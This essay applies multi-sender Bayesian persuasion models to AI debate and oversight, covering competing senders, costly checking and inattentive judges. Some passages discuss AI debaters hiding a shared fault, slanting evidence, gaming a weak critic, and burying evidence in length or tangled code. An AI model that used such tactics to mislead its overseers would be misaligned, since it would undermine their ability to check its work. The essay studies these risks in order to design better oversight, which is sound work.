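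The main papers on the effect of adding a second sender are *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) and *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016). Both appeared in journals in 2017.

### Evidence that nobody can take back

In these models, several senders choose their signals, such as clinical trials or forensic tests, at the same time and before any of them knows the truth. The judge sees every test and every result, and forms a posterior from all of them. Each sender cares only about what the judge ends up believing.

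Each sender can therefore add to what the judge learns from the others, but can't subtract from it. If Bob orders a DNA test, Alice can order more tests, but she can't stop the judge from seeing his result. If at least two senders can each run any test they like, an outcome is an equilibrium exactly when none of them would gain by adding information to it.

Full revelation is always an equilibrium, even if every sender would prefer to keep the judge ignorant, because nobody can add anything to it. If Bob reveals everything, Alice loses nothing by doing the same. An equilibrium like that is not very convincing, and Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that all the senders would be at least as happy with a less informative one if it exists. The important question for debate is whether anything less than full revelation can also be an equilibrium.

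### A prosecutor and a defender

In the prosecutor's case, only full revelation can be an equilibrium once there is also a defender who wants an acquittal whatever the facts, and both lawyers can order any test they like. The prior probability of guilt is still 0.3, and the judge convicts at a posterior of 0.5 or more. A defender working alone would order no tests, because the judge would then acquit everyone.

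Suppose the prosecutor runs the investigation that leaves the judge's probability of guilt at either 0 or 0.5. At 0.5 the judge convicts for certain, so the defender has nothing to lose from another test. A perfect test would move the probability to either 0 or 1, and half of these defendants would go free. The defender also gains from a perfect test at any higher probability below 1. At 0.8, it would free one defendant in five.

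When the posterior is above 0 but below 0.5, the judge acquits, so the prosecutor can't lose by seeking more evidence. At 0.2, for example, a test that splits the posterior into 0 and 0.5 would produce a conviction 40% of the time. Unless the judge is already certain, one lawyer or the other always gains from more evidence. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore full revelation, with 30 convictions, 70 acquittals and no mistakes.

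This can happen even if neither lawyer wants it. When the judge's posterior is 0.5, the defender would do better with a test that moved it to 0.49 about 98% of the time, and to 1 otherwise, than with a perfect test, because the first would free nearly everyone. But the prosecutor could then split the 0.49 posterior into 0 and 0.5 and win almost all of those cases back.

Stretching a string over the graph of each sender's payoff gives the same answer. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that a posterior can occur in equilibrium only if every sender's graph touches its own string there. The prosecutor's graph touches its string at 0 and from 0.5 upwards, and the defender's touches its string below 0.5 and at 1. Only 0 and 1 are in both sets, so no other posterior can occur in equilibrium. One can therefore find every equilibrium by looking at each sender separately, without working out how they respond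 to one another.

### What each debater must be able to reveal

Competition can also reduce what the judge learns. In an example from Gentzkow and Kamenica, two companies each sell a drug that works for a given patient with probability 0.2, independently of the other drug. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can either reveal which patients its drug works for or reveal nothing.

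| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

The table gives the share of patients who buy from companies 1 and 2. Both companies would sell more if both revealed, but whatever one does, the other sells more by staying silent. So neither reveals anything, although they would reveal everything if they could make a deal. If each company could also test its rival's drug, it would be happy to expose the rival's failures, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

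Gentzkow and Kamenica call the set of available signals Blackwell-connected if any sender, acting alone, can raise what the judge learns to any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. Write ⟨π₋ᵢ⟩ for what the judge learns from everyone except sender *i*. For every feasible outcome τ, the condition is

$$\tau\ \text{at least as informative as}\ \langle\pi_{-i}\rangle\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some signal}\ \pi_i\ \text{gives}\ \langle\pi_{-i}\cup\pi_i\rangle=\tau .$$

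Two debaters meet the condition if both can quote anything from the same file of evidence. They do not meet it if each has a private file, or if each can run at most ten tests when together they could run twenty.

They then prove that collusion never produces a more informative outcome than competition, whatever the senders' preferences, if and only if the signals are Blackwell-connected. Collusion means choosing signals to maximise the senders' total payoff. Suppose the colluding senders would reveal more than they do in some competitive equilibrium. Since the collusive outcome has the higher total payoff, at least one sender must prefer it. If the signals are Blackwell-connected, that sender could add the missing information alone, so the competitive outcome was not an equilibrium. If they are not, there is some missing information that a sender can't add alone. There are always preferences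 under which only that sender wants to add it, and collusion can then reveal more than competition.

Under the theorem, competition and collusion can still inform the judge about different things. Suppose two senders both gain if the judge learns the answer to an important question but not the answer to a trivial one. If they colluded, they would reveal only the important answer. But competition has an equilibrium in which both reveal only the trivial answer, which leaves the judge worse off than collusion would. Neither sender can hide the trivial answer alone, so neither gains by adding the important one.

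### Separate experiments

The comparison with collusion is of little use in a debate with one winner, because two debaters whose payoffs always add up to the same total gain nothing by colluding. The prosecutor and defender could also each design a test around the exact result of the other's, which two debaters who commission separate studies can't do.

Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, show that opposed senders usually end up revealing everything even so. In their model, knowing the truth, one could not predict anything more about one sender's result from the other's. Each sender can choose any such experiment with a finite number of possible results. The judge learns the truth in every equilibrium if and only if, for every pair of states *k* and *l*, some sender *i* and some λ between 0 and 1 satisfy

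$$u_i\big(\lambda\delta_k+(1-\lambda)\delta_l\big)\ \ne\ \lambda u_i(\delta_k)+(1-\lambda)u_i(\delta_l),$$

where *u*ᵢ is the sender's payoff from the judge's belief and δₖ is certainty that the state is *k*. In words, for any two possibilities that the judge might confuse, at least one sender must care whether the judge can tell them apart. (The proof also needs a mild technical condition on payoffs.) With only two states, it is enough that the senders aren't indifferent to everything.

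This holds because either sender can reveal the truth without the other's help, and so can guarantee the payoff from full revelation. Since one sender's gain is the other's loss, neither can get more than this in equilibrium. But if one sender leaves any doubt, the other can get more, so in equilibrium both reveal everything.

Suppose the defender chooses a test that is right 90% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. The prosecutor separately chooses a test that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 1 in 21 innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, about three guilty and three innocent ones get "guilty" from the prosecutor's test and "innocent" from the defender's. The posterior probability of guilt for this pair of results is exactly 0.5, so the judge convicts whenever the prosecutor's test returns "guilty". This leads to about 33 convictions,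 compared with 30 under full revelation, so the defender would have done better to reveal everything.

The pressure gets weaker as the evidence improves. If the defender's test is right 99% of the time, the prosecutor gains only 0.3 extra convictions in a hundred from the same method. A perfectly rational defender would still respond to a gain that small, but a person or a trained model might not.

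When the judge chooses from a fixed list of decisions, the condition is simpler. Apart from unusual cases, the judge learns the whole truth in every equilibrium if and only if each state calls for a different decision. Otherwise the judge still learns enough to decide correctly. In one of Ravindran and Cui's examples, an oil lobbyist and an environmental lobbyist commission reports for a politician on whether climate change is a low, medium or high threat. If the politician would pass a strong law for either a medium or a high threat, the reports may not distinguish between those two levels, but the politician will still pass the same law as with full information.

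The result also survives small departures from the model. If the senders' interests are almost opposed, they reveal almost everything. The result also holds in nearly all cases when each sender can only choose how many times to repeat one standard test, as long as there is no upper limit and full revelation is also available. It fails when the choice of experiments is very narrow. Ravindran and Cui construct a case in which either sender alone would move the judge's belief from 0.5 to about 0.25 or 0.75. When both take part, each runs a nearly useless test that is just strong enough to spoil the other's plan, and the judge's belief ends up between 0.47 and 0.53. The payoffs are contrived, but the case shows that opposed interests aren't enough by themselves to make senders reveal everything.

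Full revelation is harder to guarantee when debaters take turns, as AI debaters usually do. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that senders who move in sequence may all stay quiet, because each expects that speaking would provoke a more damaging reply. Ravindran and Cui find cases where even senders with opposed interests are certain to reveal everything only if they move simultaneously, not if they take turns.

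### Debaters who know only their own side

A debater may know a lot about its own answer and very little about its opponent's. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) studies two sellers who each know only the quality of their own product. The same setup fits two AI models that each submit a program and know only whether their own works. The judge gains 1 by adopting a program that works, loses 1 by adopting one that doesn't, and may adopt neither program. Each model wants the judge to adopt its program.

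Let *x* be the probability that both programs work, *y* that only the first does, and *z* that only the second does. If the judge is equally sure of both, it picks the first with probability *p*. Honest reports are an equilibrium exactly when

$$p\,x\ge y\quad\text{and}\quad(1-p)\,x\ge z .$$

With a fair coin, both programs must work at least twice as often as either one works alone. A model that exaggerates loses to a rival whose program certainly works, so exaggeration hurts it only if good rivals are common. Suppose instead that all four combinations of working and failing programs are equally likely. An honest model wins 3/8 of the time. If it always claims success, the judge learns nothing from the claim but still adopts its program whenever the rival admits failure, because the program has a one-half chance of working and the judge expects no loss from adopting it. The model then wins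 half the time.

Teja and colleagues prove that the judge can restore honesty for any prior by committing to a randomized rule. The judge adopts the first program with a probability equal to its belief that only that program works, plus *p* times its belief that both do, and treats the second program the same way. Posteriors must average to the prior, so a model's reports can't change how often it wins overall. The model that always claims success therefore goes back to winning 3/8 of the time.

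For the same reason, this rule does not reward a model for being honest. Honest reporting is an equilibrium under the rule, but so is silence. The judge must also be willing to reject a program that probably works, even though it would regret doing so at the time.

### Competing senders in the laboratory

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) tested the effect of a second sender in an experiment with 197 students at the University of Arizona. A computer drew a ball from a box with three red balls and seven blue ones, and the receiver earned money for guessing its colour. The first sender earned money whenever the receiver guessed red, and could choose among three devices. A perfect device always showed the true colour, a noisy one showed red for every red ball and for 20% of the blue ones, and the third showed nothing.

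In half the sessions, a second sender earned money when the receiver guessed blue. This sender saw the first sender's device and its result, then chose from a similar set in which the noisy device favoured blue. The students played 30 rounds in fixed roles. In theory, the first sender should always choose the noisy device when alone and the perfect one when facing a rival.

Senders who were alone mostly followed the theory, choosing the noisy device 66% of the time and the perfect device 25%. With a rival, first senders chose the noisy device 48% of the time and the perfect device only 34%. The drop for the noisy device was statistically significant, but the rise for the perfect device was not.

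Receivers still guessed correctly more often with two senders (93%) than with one (86%). A receiver who always made the best use of the evidence would have improved from 87.9% to 95.6%. About 73% of that increase came from what the second sender added, and only 27% from first senders becoming more open when they faced a possible reply. The split was about even when Wu and Ye excluded first senders who often chose to show nothing and who may not have understood the game.

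First senders had some reason to stick with the noisy device. The perfect device is better only if the second sender replies well and the receiver then makes the right guess. After a red result from the noisy device, second senders chose the best reply 56% of the time and showed nothing 14% of the time. When the two noisy devices disagreed, receivers made the better guess, blue, only 77% of the time. Because of these mistakes, first senders earned about the same from the noisy device as from the perfect one.

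### A weaker opponent

An opponent who catches some false claims may not improve the verdicts at all if the other side adapts. Suppose the defender always searches for proof of innocence but finds it for only 40% of innocent defendants. The prosecutor knows this and can make the investigation laxer, so that it returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 50 of the 70 innocent ones. The defender clears 20 of those 50. The judge then faces 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, puts the chance of guilt at 0.5, and convicts all 60, as if there were no defender.

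The defender makes a difference only if they find proof of innocence for more than 4/7, or 57%, of innocent defendants. At 80%, the prosecutor cannot do better than ordering no investigation. The judge then convicts the 30 guilty defendants and the 14 innocent ones whom the defender could not clear, and is right 86% of the time.

The same could happen when a developer trains a model against a critic that misses many errors. A measured detection rate of 40% describes only the arguments the model makes now, and the model may learn to make weaker ones. The calculation assumes that the model, like the prosecutor, can commit to a signal.

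### Opponents who share an interest

Debaters who want opposite verdicts may still want to keep the same information from the judge. Gentzkow and Kamenica change the trial so that the defendant is a terrorist who has confessed, and the judge should convict only if the CIA obtained the confession without torture. The lawyers want opposite verdicts, but both also want to keep terrorist organisations unsure of the CIA's methods. Let *c* be the weight they give to this shared goal. For *c* between 4 and 25, the equilibrium posteriors are those at most 1/2 − 1/√*c* or at least 1/2 + 1/√*c*.

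If *c* is 16, the lawyers have no reason to add anything once the judge's belief is at or below 0.25, or at or above 0.75. From a prior of 0.3, they may leave the belief at 0.25 in 90% of cases and at 0.75 in the other 10%. The judge is then right 75% of the time, compared with 70% without evidence. Two copies of one AI model might share such an interest if, for example, training had taught both to hide the same fault.

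More debaters help only if their biases differ. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, consider a doctor who consults AI models from several drug companies. Each model's objective rewards good treatment but also favours its own company's drugs. The biases cancel out, so the average of the models' objectives matches the doctor's. The companies commit to how their models behave by releasing them with fixed weights.

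Collina and colleagues prove that the doctor does as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned model if two conditions hold. Such a model must be able to lead the doctor to the best decision, and some weighted mix of the models' aims must match the doctor's. No mix will match if every model favours the same drug. In their tests on opinion surveys, a mix of language models' answers came closer to a person's views than any single model's answers did.

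The condition also fails for two debaters who care only about winning, since no mix of "always convict" and "always acquit" rewards a correct verdict. For them, the argument for competition must rely on the zero-sum results.

### A judge who cannot take in the reply

All of these models assume that the judge takes in everything without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica say their main results need this assumption because it prevents any sender from drowning out another with useless messages. Without it, the defender can still order the test that would punish a vague prosecutor, but the test may have no effect.

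Suppose the prosecutor again runs the investigation that returns "guilty" for 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants. The defender orders a perfect test for all sixty, but each result takes the judge a day to understand. A judge with no time still puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 for each defendant and convicts all sixty, as if the defender had done nothing. A judge with twenty days can study twenty results chosen at random, clears ten innocent defendants on average, and convicts the other fifty.

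Full revelation would give the prosecutor only thirty convictions, so being vague adds twenty. Each extra day the judge has for reading reduces that gain by half a conviction, and the gain disappears only when the judge has time to read all sixty results. Even then, the prosecutor could recover some of it by submitting enough paperwork to use up a few of those days.

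## When checking costs the judge time or attention

When each check takes time or attention, the judge has to decide whether it is worth making, unlike a judge with a fixed number of checks, who has no reason to save them. A debater can influence this decision, as the example of the prosecutor's trial shows. As before, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3 and a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge. But now, after hearing the result of the investigation, the judge can learn for certain whether the defendant is guilty by spending time or attention that reduces the judge's payoff by *c*.

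### A check that the judge never buys

Suppose the investigation returns "guilty" and the judge's posterior probability of guilt is *m*, which is at least 0.5. If a correct verdict is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, convicting at once has an expected value of *m*. Checking first guarantees a correct verdict but uses time or attention worth *c*, which leaves 1 − *c*. The judge therefore does better by checking when 1 − *m*, the chance that the defendant is innocent, is greater than *c*.

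The prosecutor wants to avoid checks, because each one frees a defendant whom the investigation wrongly incriminated. The best investigation is therefore just accurate enough to make checking not worth the price. It raises *m* to 1 − *c*, or leaves it at 0.5 if the price is 0.5 or more. The guilty 30% of defendants then make up a share 1 − *c* of all those convicted, so for prices up to 0.5,

$$\text{convictions}=\frac{0.3}{1-c},\qquad \text{wrongful convictions}=\frac{0.3\,c}{1-c}.$$

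| Price of a check | Posterior after "guilty" | Convictions | Wrongful convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 42.9% | 12.9% | 87.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 37.5% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 33.3% | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 30.3% | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The judge never checks anyone in any row of the table, but being able to check still protects the judge. An "innocent" result is always right, and a "guilty" result is always just reliable enough for the judge to accept it without checking. The judge makes nine times as many mistakes when the effort of checking is 0.5 as when it is 0.1.

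The number of checks is therefore a poor measure of safety. The judge's records would show no checks whether there were 30 wrongful convictions in a hundred or three. Someone who saw only those records might conclude that the judge didn't need to be able to check, and take that ability away to save money. Once the prosecutor found out, wrongful convictions would rise to 30 in a hundred.

A judge who checks constantly may not be making mistakes either. A prosecutor who can't commit to an investigation loses nothing by calling every defendant guilty. If each check is as bad for the judge as 0.1 mistakes, the judge would then check all hundred defendants and get every verdict right, but the checking would be as bad as 10 mistakes. The judge is better off with the committed prosecutor, because the judge then makes 3.3 mistakes and doesn't check anyone.

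### When the price varies between judges

If checking takes less effort for some judges than for others, the prosecutor may do better to let some of them check. Suppose the effort is 0.1 for half of all judges and 0.5 for the other half, and the prosecutor can't tell which kind is presiding. An investigation whose "guilty" result gives a posterior of 0.9 would deter both kinds from checking and produce convictions 33.3% of the time. The original investigation, with a posterior of 0.5, does better for the prosecutor, with an average conviction rate of 45%. Judges for whom checking takes more effort convict 60% of defendants without checking, while the others check every "guilty" result and convict 30%.

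The prosecutor switches to the more accurate investigation only if more than eight in nine judges can check with little time or attention. Below that share, careful judges protect only themselves. Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) argue in *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* that easier checking may even make messages to a large audience vaguer, although the special case they work through is internally inconsistent.

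### Buying evidence a little at a time

Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, prove that a sender can head off checking in a much wider class of problems. The receiver sees the sender's evidence for free and can then buy more from an independent source, in any amount and of any kind. The price depends on how much the extra evidence reduces the receiver's uncertainty. If the sender's message leaves the receiver with belief μ, and the extra evidence leads to various beliefs γ, the price is

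$$\lambda\big(F(\mu)-\mathbb{E}[F(\gamma)]\big),$$

where *F* measures uncertainty and λ sets how expensive it is to reduce. The usual choice for *F* is entropy, which is highest when all possibilities are equally likely and zero when the receiver is certain.

There is always an equilibrium in which the receiver checks nothing. The sender can include in the original message, with no extra effort, whatever the receiver would have learned by checking. The receiver then reaches the same beliefs and makes the same decisions, so the sender loses nothing, and the receiver saves the time or attention that checking would have taken.

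When the effort of checking is based on entropy, the prosecutor has to raise the posterior to 1/(1 + *e*^(−1/λ)), and the rate of wrongful convictions is 0.3 × *e*^(−1/λ). This is 4.1% when λ is 0.5 and 18.2% when λ is 2. The option to check always helps the judge at least a little here, because a judge who is almost undecided needs only a little evidence and can get it with little effort. When checking took a fixed effort, the option did not help the judge once that effort reached 0.5.

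Matysková and Montes also show that a sender never gains when information becomes easier for the receiver to acquire. The receiver does at least as well as before if the sender benefits from persuasion and there are two possible states and two possible decisions, as in a dispute with a yes-or-no verdict. With more than two decisions, easier access to information can hurt the receiver.

In the paper's example, an adviser thinks that a client overreacts. The truth is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the client chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. The client's target is twice the truth, the adviser's target is the truth itself, and each loses the square of the distance between the client's choice and their own target. If the client has no other source, the adviser leaves the client 87.5% sure of the truth, the highest certainty at which the client will still choose 1 over 2. If the client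 can also gather evidence, with λ at 15, a client who was 87.5% sure would gather some and might move to 2. The adviser therefore stops at 84.4%. The client then gathers no evidence, and the client's expected loss rises from 2 to about 2.25. The adviser reveals everything only when evidence becomes easy enough to gather.

### A cheap test that makes mistakes

Senders may welcome checks if the judge can buy only one kind of test, with a fixed fee and a fixed accuracy. Matysková and Montes note that their result can fail in this case, and it fails badly in the trial.

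Suppose the judge can run a test that lowers the judge's payoff by 0.05 and is right 80% of the time, for guilty and innocent defendants alike. The prosecutor's best investigation now sorts defendants into two groups. Ten in a hundred have a posterior probability of guilt of 0.75, high enough for the judge to convict them without a test. The other ninety have a posterior of 0.25, just high enough to make the test worth running.

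The test comes back positive for an average of 31.5 of the ninety defendants, 13.5 of whom are innocent. In total, the judge convicts 41.5 defendants, 16 of them wrongly, and acquits 4.5 who are guilty. The judge therefore gets 79.5 verdicts right after ninety tests. A judge who could run a perfect test at a cost of 0.25 would never use it and would get 90 verdicts right. The prosecutor tolerates the imperfect test because its mistakes lead to convictions that the investigation alone could not have produced.

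### Paying to read the evidence

So far, the judge has read the prosecutor's report without effort, and only outside evidence has been costly. Suppose instead that there is no outside evidence and that reading the report costs the judge *r*. The judge decides whether to read it before knowing what it contains.

The prosecutor's original investigation is no longer worth reading, because it leaves the judge right 70% of the time, and the judge can match that by acquitting everyone. To get the judge to read, the prosecutor has to raise the judge's accuracy by *r*, the gain that makes reading worth the effort, and has no reason to raise it further. If *r* is 0.1, the prosecutor cuts wrongful convictions from 30% to 20% of all defendants, so the judge convicts half of them and is right 80% of the time. The conviction rate is 0.6 − *r* until *r* reaches 0.3, where the prosecutor reveals everything,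 and above 0.3 no report is worth reading.

Wrongful convictions therefore become more common when checking takes more effort, but less common when reading does, provided the judge still reads. The judge doesn't gain from this reduction, because the effort of reading offsets the whole improvement. The reduction also depends on the judge acquitting by default, because a prosecutor who expected a conviction without any evidence would be happy for the judge to read nothing.

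Bloedel and Segal find the same pressure in a richer model, in which the judge chooses how closely to read. When there are two possible states, a sender who only wants a yes provides more information than if reading took no effort, to make the message worth the judge's attention. Dong Wei's 2021 article *Persuasion under costly learning* studies a similar problem, and Matysková and Montes report that the judge's payoff there does not always rise as reading gets easier. If reading takes almost no effort, the judge will process nearly any message, so the sender can provide very little useful information.

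These models measure the receiver's effort differently. In Wei's model, effort depends on how much the receiver learns about the state. In Bloedel and Segal's, the effort goes into working out which message the sender sent, and it is proportional to the mutual information between the message and what the receiver perceives. A receiver who reads a noisy message closely therefore spends effort on the noise as well. In the original trial, learning whether the investigation returned "guilty" or "innocent" takes 0.97 bits of information. Only 0.28 of those bits are about whether the defendant is guilty, and the rest are about which innocent defendants the investigation happened to incriminate. Wei's model suits a judge who studies data, while Bloedel and Segal's suits one who has to decipher what someone has written.

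When the truth can take many values, Bloedel and Segal find that a sender with opposed interests writes detailed messages to exploit the receiver's inattention. For example, a shop that wants to sell as much as possible may gain by describing its products in enough detail that distracted customers buy some of the bad ones.

All these senders commit to their messages in advance. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) drops this assumption and has the sender produce evidence over time, at a cost to both sides, while the receiver can stop listening at any moment. If the costs are small enough, there are equilibria close to the prosecutor's ideal, close to full revelation, and everywhere in between. In the trial, that would allow any conviction rate from about 30% to about 60%, so we can't predict how well the judge will do from low costs alone.

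### Why an honest critic may leave things out

A sender whose only goal is a good decision may also withhold information from a judge who must spend effort to process it. In *Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study a sender who cares about the quality of the receiver's decision but not about the effort behind it. They prove that full information is guaranteed to be best only if there is a single issue. With several issues, leaving some information out can lead the receiver to pay attention to the rest.

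They work out an example in *Optimal Attention Management* (2020). The correct answer to each exam question is true (1), false (−1) or uncertain (0). The student may answer with any number from −1 to 1 and loses marks equal to the square of the error. Learning costs the student κ times the squared distance between their belief before and after. If two neighbouring messages lead to beliefs *v* and *v*′ and to answers *a* and *a*′, the student bothers to tell them apart only when

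$$|a-a'|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\kappa}\,\lVert v-v'\rVert .$$

The left side is how much the distinction changes the answer, and the right side reflects how much effort it takes.

Suppose there are ninety questions, thirty of each kind, and κ is 0.6. If the teacher reveals every answer, telling "true" from "uncertain" changes the student's answer by 1. This is less than the right side, 1.10, so the student doesn't make the distinction. The student learns only which way each question seems to lean, and takes each uncertain one for one side or the other at random. The student then answers 2/3 or −2/3 every time, with an average squared error of 0.22.

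Suppose the teacher moves three of the true questions and three of the false ones into the "uncertain" group. The answers for neighbouring groups are still 1 apart, but the right side falls to 0.96 because the groups are slightly more alike. The student attends to all three groups and gets only the six moved questions wrong. The average squared error falls to 0.07, although the teacher provides less information.

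If attention takes more effort, the teacher does better to exaggerate by presenting uncertain questions as leaning one way. Bloedel's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* describes a different policy for a friendly sender whose receiver must work to decipher messages. The sender gives a plain recommendation when the right decision is clear-cut and saves the details for closer cases, where the receiver's attention is more useful. Courts do something similar when they exclude evidence. Lipnowski and colleagues cite a 2012 model by Lester, Persico and Visschers in which a judge can reduce sentencing errors by keeping some evidence from the jury.

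Two results limit how far this applies to debate. A friendly sender has no reason to hold anything back when there are only two possible states, such as an answer being right or wrong. Bloedel and Segal also show that full disclosure is best if the receiver has a fixed capacity for information and loses nothing by using it. A judge with a fixed hour for checking is closer to this case than one who can stop early. However, both kinds of judge in these models know how the evidence is organised and can go straight to the useful part. A person facing a hundred pages may have to read most of them to find the ones that matter.

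### Two senders and a judge who reads only one report

In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent*, Jain and Whitmeyer (2020) study two senders competing to persuade a judge like this. Their setup fits two AI models that have each written a program. Each program works with probability μ, independently of the other, and the judge has to adopt one. Each model tries to get its own program adopted and commits to a report about that program alone. The judge reads one report as closely as they like, then decides whether to read the other.

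The judge pays for learning about the programs, and the length of the reports doesn't matter. If reading leads to various beliefs *x* about a program, with a distribution *q*, the cost is

$$C(q)=\int k\,(x-\mu)^2\,dq(x).$$

Suppose that μ is 0.5, *k* is 1 and both reports reveal everything. If the judge reads one report closely enough to move their belief up or down by *d*, the program they adopt works with probability 0.5 + *d*/2, and the reading subtracts *d*² from their payoff. The best value of *d* is 1/4, so the judge reads until the program seems either 75% or 25% likely to work. At 75% they adopt it, and at 25% they adopt the other program without reading its report. The adopted program works 62.5% of the time.

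The two reports are partial substitutes, so reading the second as well would bring no net gain. *Competitive Disclosure of Information to a Rationally Inattentive Consumer* (2021), Jain and Whitmeyer's later version of the paper, gives the example of a consumer who is already 95% sure that the first product is good. Learning about the second can raise the chance of a good purchase by at most five percentage points, and achieving that gain would take very precise information, which requires a great deal of attention. Jain and Whitmeyer prove that for any prior, if learning takes enough effort, it is best to learn from exactly one sender.

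If one model publishes a vague report, the judge reads the other's report instead, to the same depth. Each model still wins half the time, so neither gains anything by hiding information. For any prior, once attention costs exceed some threshold, there is an equilibrium in which the judge learns as much as if the judge had written both reports.

The result requires both competition and an attention cost. With one sender, Wei found that the sender always restricts what the receiver learns. With two senders and no attention cost, revealing everything is not an equilibrium in this model. Suppose 50 of 100 programs work and the rival reveals everything. A model that does the same wins half the time. It could instead report "works" for 49 of its programs and "probably fails" for the other 51, one of which works. A program with a 1 in 51 chance of working still beats one that certainly fails, so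 the model now wins about 62% of the time. A judge who stops reading at 25% never notices the difference between a 1 in 51 chance and no chance, so the model gains nothing by reporting this way.

In a debate, Alice and Bob argue about one shared fact, so if the judge learns that Alice is right, Bob must be wrong. The two programs, by contrast, may both work or both fail. Opposed senders revealed everything about a shared fact when attention took the judge no effort. If attention does take effort, sharing the fact should make the two reports even closer substitutes, since a judge who can read the whole truth in Bob's report loses nothing when Alice is vague.

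But each sender in Jain and Whitmeyer's model controls evidence only about its own product. The model doesn't cover a critic who attacks someone else's answer, or a debater who makes an opponent's evidence harder to find. The judge also has to choose one of the two products. If the judge can reject both, the result holds only when that option isn't too attractive.

### Making evidence expensive to check

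A debater can often make checking take more effort by writing more or by writing less clearly. If the prosecutor could raise the effort of a check from 0.1 to 0.5, the conviction rate would rise from 33.3% to 60%. Each increase adds more than the last: going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about four percentage points, while going from 0.4 to 0.5 adds ten. Above 0.5, further confusion gains the prosecutor nothing, because the prosecutor no longer has to worry that the judge will check.

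Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, finds that when the law makes a single firm disclose something unwelcome, the firm may deliberately bury it among other facts or make the product itself more complicated. Firms that compete for attention can also leave consumers knowing less, so competition doesn't solve the problem.

Suppose a judge can read twenty pages and picks them at random from everything the debaters submit. Bob's case depends on one page. If each debater submits ten pages, the judge is certain to read it. If Alice adds twenty pages of filler, the chance falls to a half, and if Bob responds with twenty more, it falls to a third. The judge could defend against Alice's filler by reading ten pages from each side, but Bob's extra pages would still make the judge less likely to read the one his case depends on.

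Length mainly helps the side that wins if the judge gives up. In the trial, the judge acquits by default, so a defender gains by making the prosecutor's evidence hard to find. A prosecutor who writes an unreadable report gets no convictions, so the prosecutor wants the report to be easy to read but still hard to check.

A sensible judge might also treat needless length as a bad sign. If debaters choose how long to be after they know how strong their case is, the unraveling that exposes silent sellers could expose long-winded debaters too. Debaters with strong cases would keep their arguments short enough to check, so the judge would infer a weak case from a long argument. But this requires the judge to know how short a sound argument could have been, which is hard to tell for a long proof or a large change to a program.

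An earlier version of Persson's paper (2013) suggests rules that restrict communication, and a word limit is the simplest such rule. In the trial, a limit that stopped the prosecutor from raising the effort of a check above 0.3 would hold wrongful convictions to 12.9%. Word limits also stopped long critiques from winning almost automatically in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

However, a word limit restricts how much the judge has to read, but not how much work it takes to check a claim. A debater can say in ten words that a result follows from a certain theorem, and the judge may need an afternoon to find out whether it does. A tight limit can even make checking harder, because an honest debater may have to drop the references and working that let the judge check a claim quickly. If this raises the effort of a check from 0.1 to 0.2, the prosecutor facing the same increase could raise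 the rate of wrongful convictions from 3.3% to 7.5%. Excluding references and working from the word count would avoid this.

Persson concludes that format rules, such as a plain-language requirement, can also fail when firms make the product itself more complicated, and that regulators may then need to control product design. An AI model that writes tangled code creates the same difficulty, because even an honest critic needs many words to explain the code's flaws. The matching rule would apply to the code instead of the debate about it, for example by limiting the length of each function.

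## When judges become too confident or too doubtful

Most of the judges in the models so far are sometimes wrong but calibrated, meaning their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when the prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge 50% sure of guilt, half of the defendants in such cases are guilty. Human and AI judges are often miscalibrated, and a debater can then win more often than is possible in the models.

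### What a correct model rules out

A judge who follows Bayes' rule is calibrated no matter how cunning the debaters are, provided the judge has the right model of them. The judge must know how likely each possible transcript is when Alice is right and when she is wrong, allowing for all the evidence she might have picked, slanted or held back. For any transcript, the judge's posterior probability that Alice is right then equals the share of debates with that transcript in which she is right.

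This judge's posteriors average to the prior (Bayes plausibility), so the judge can't predict which way a debate will move them. A debater who knows more than the judge about how debates go can often predict this. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* examines what one person should expect another to end up believing.

Extra free checks of a finished transcript also can't make a judge with the right model less accurate on average. Suppose the judge is 70% sure that Alice is right, and a check would raise this to 90% two-thirds of the time and lower it to 30% otherwise. Without the check, the judge sides with Alice and is right 70% of the time. Switching sides whenever the check lowers confidence to 30% raises the judge's accuracy to 83%. If no result could change the verdict, the check would leave accuracy the same.

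The transcript has to be finished before the judge checks it, because debaters who expect checks may change what they say. The adviser in the earlier example, for instance, told the client less once the client could gather evidence. But if free checks of the same transcripts make a judge's verdicts worse by more than chance can explain, something in the judge's model is wrong.

### Evidence that a debater picked

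Selection neglect means treating evidence from an interested party as if it were a random sample. To avoid it, the judge has to ask how likely Alice was to show a piece of evidence *e*, and not just how common such evidence is:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid e)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{Alice shows }e\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{Alice shows }e\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

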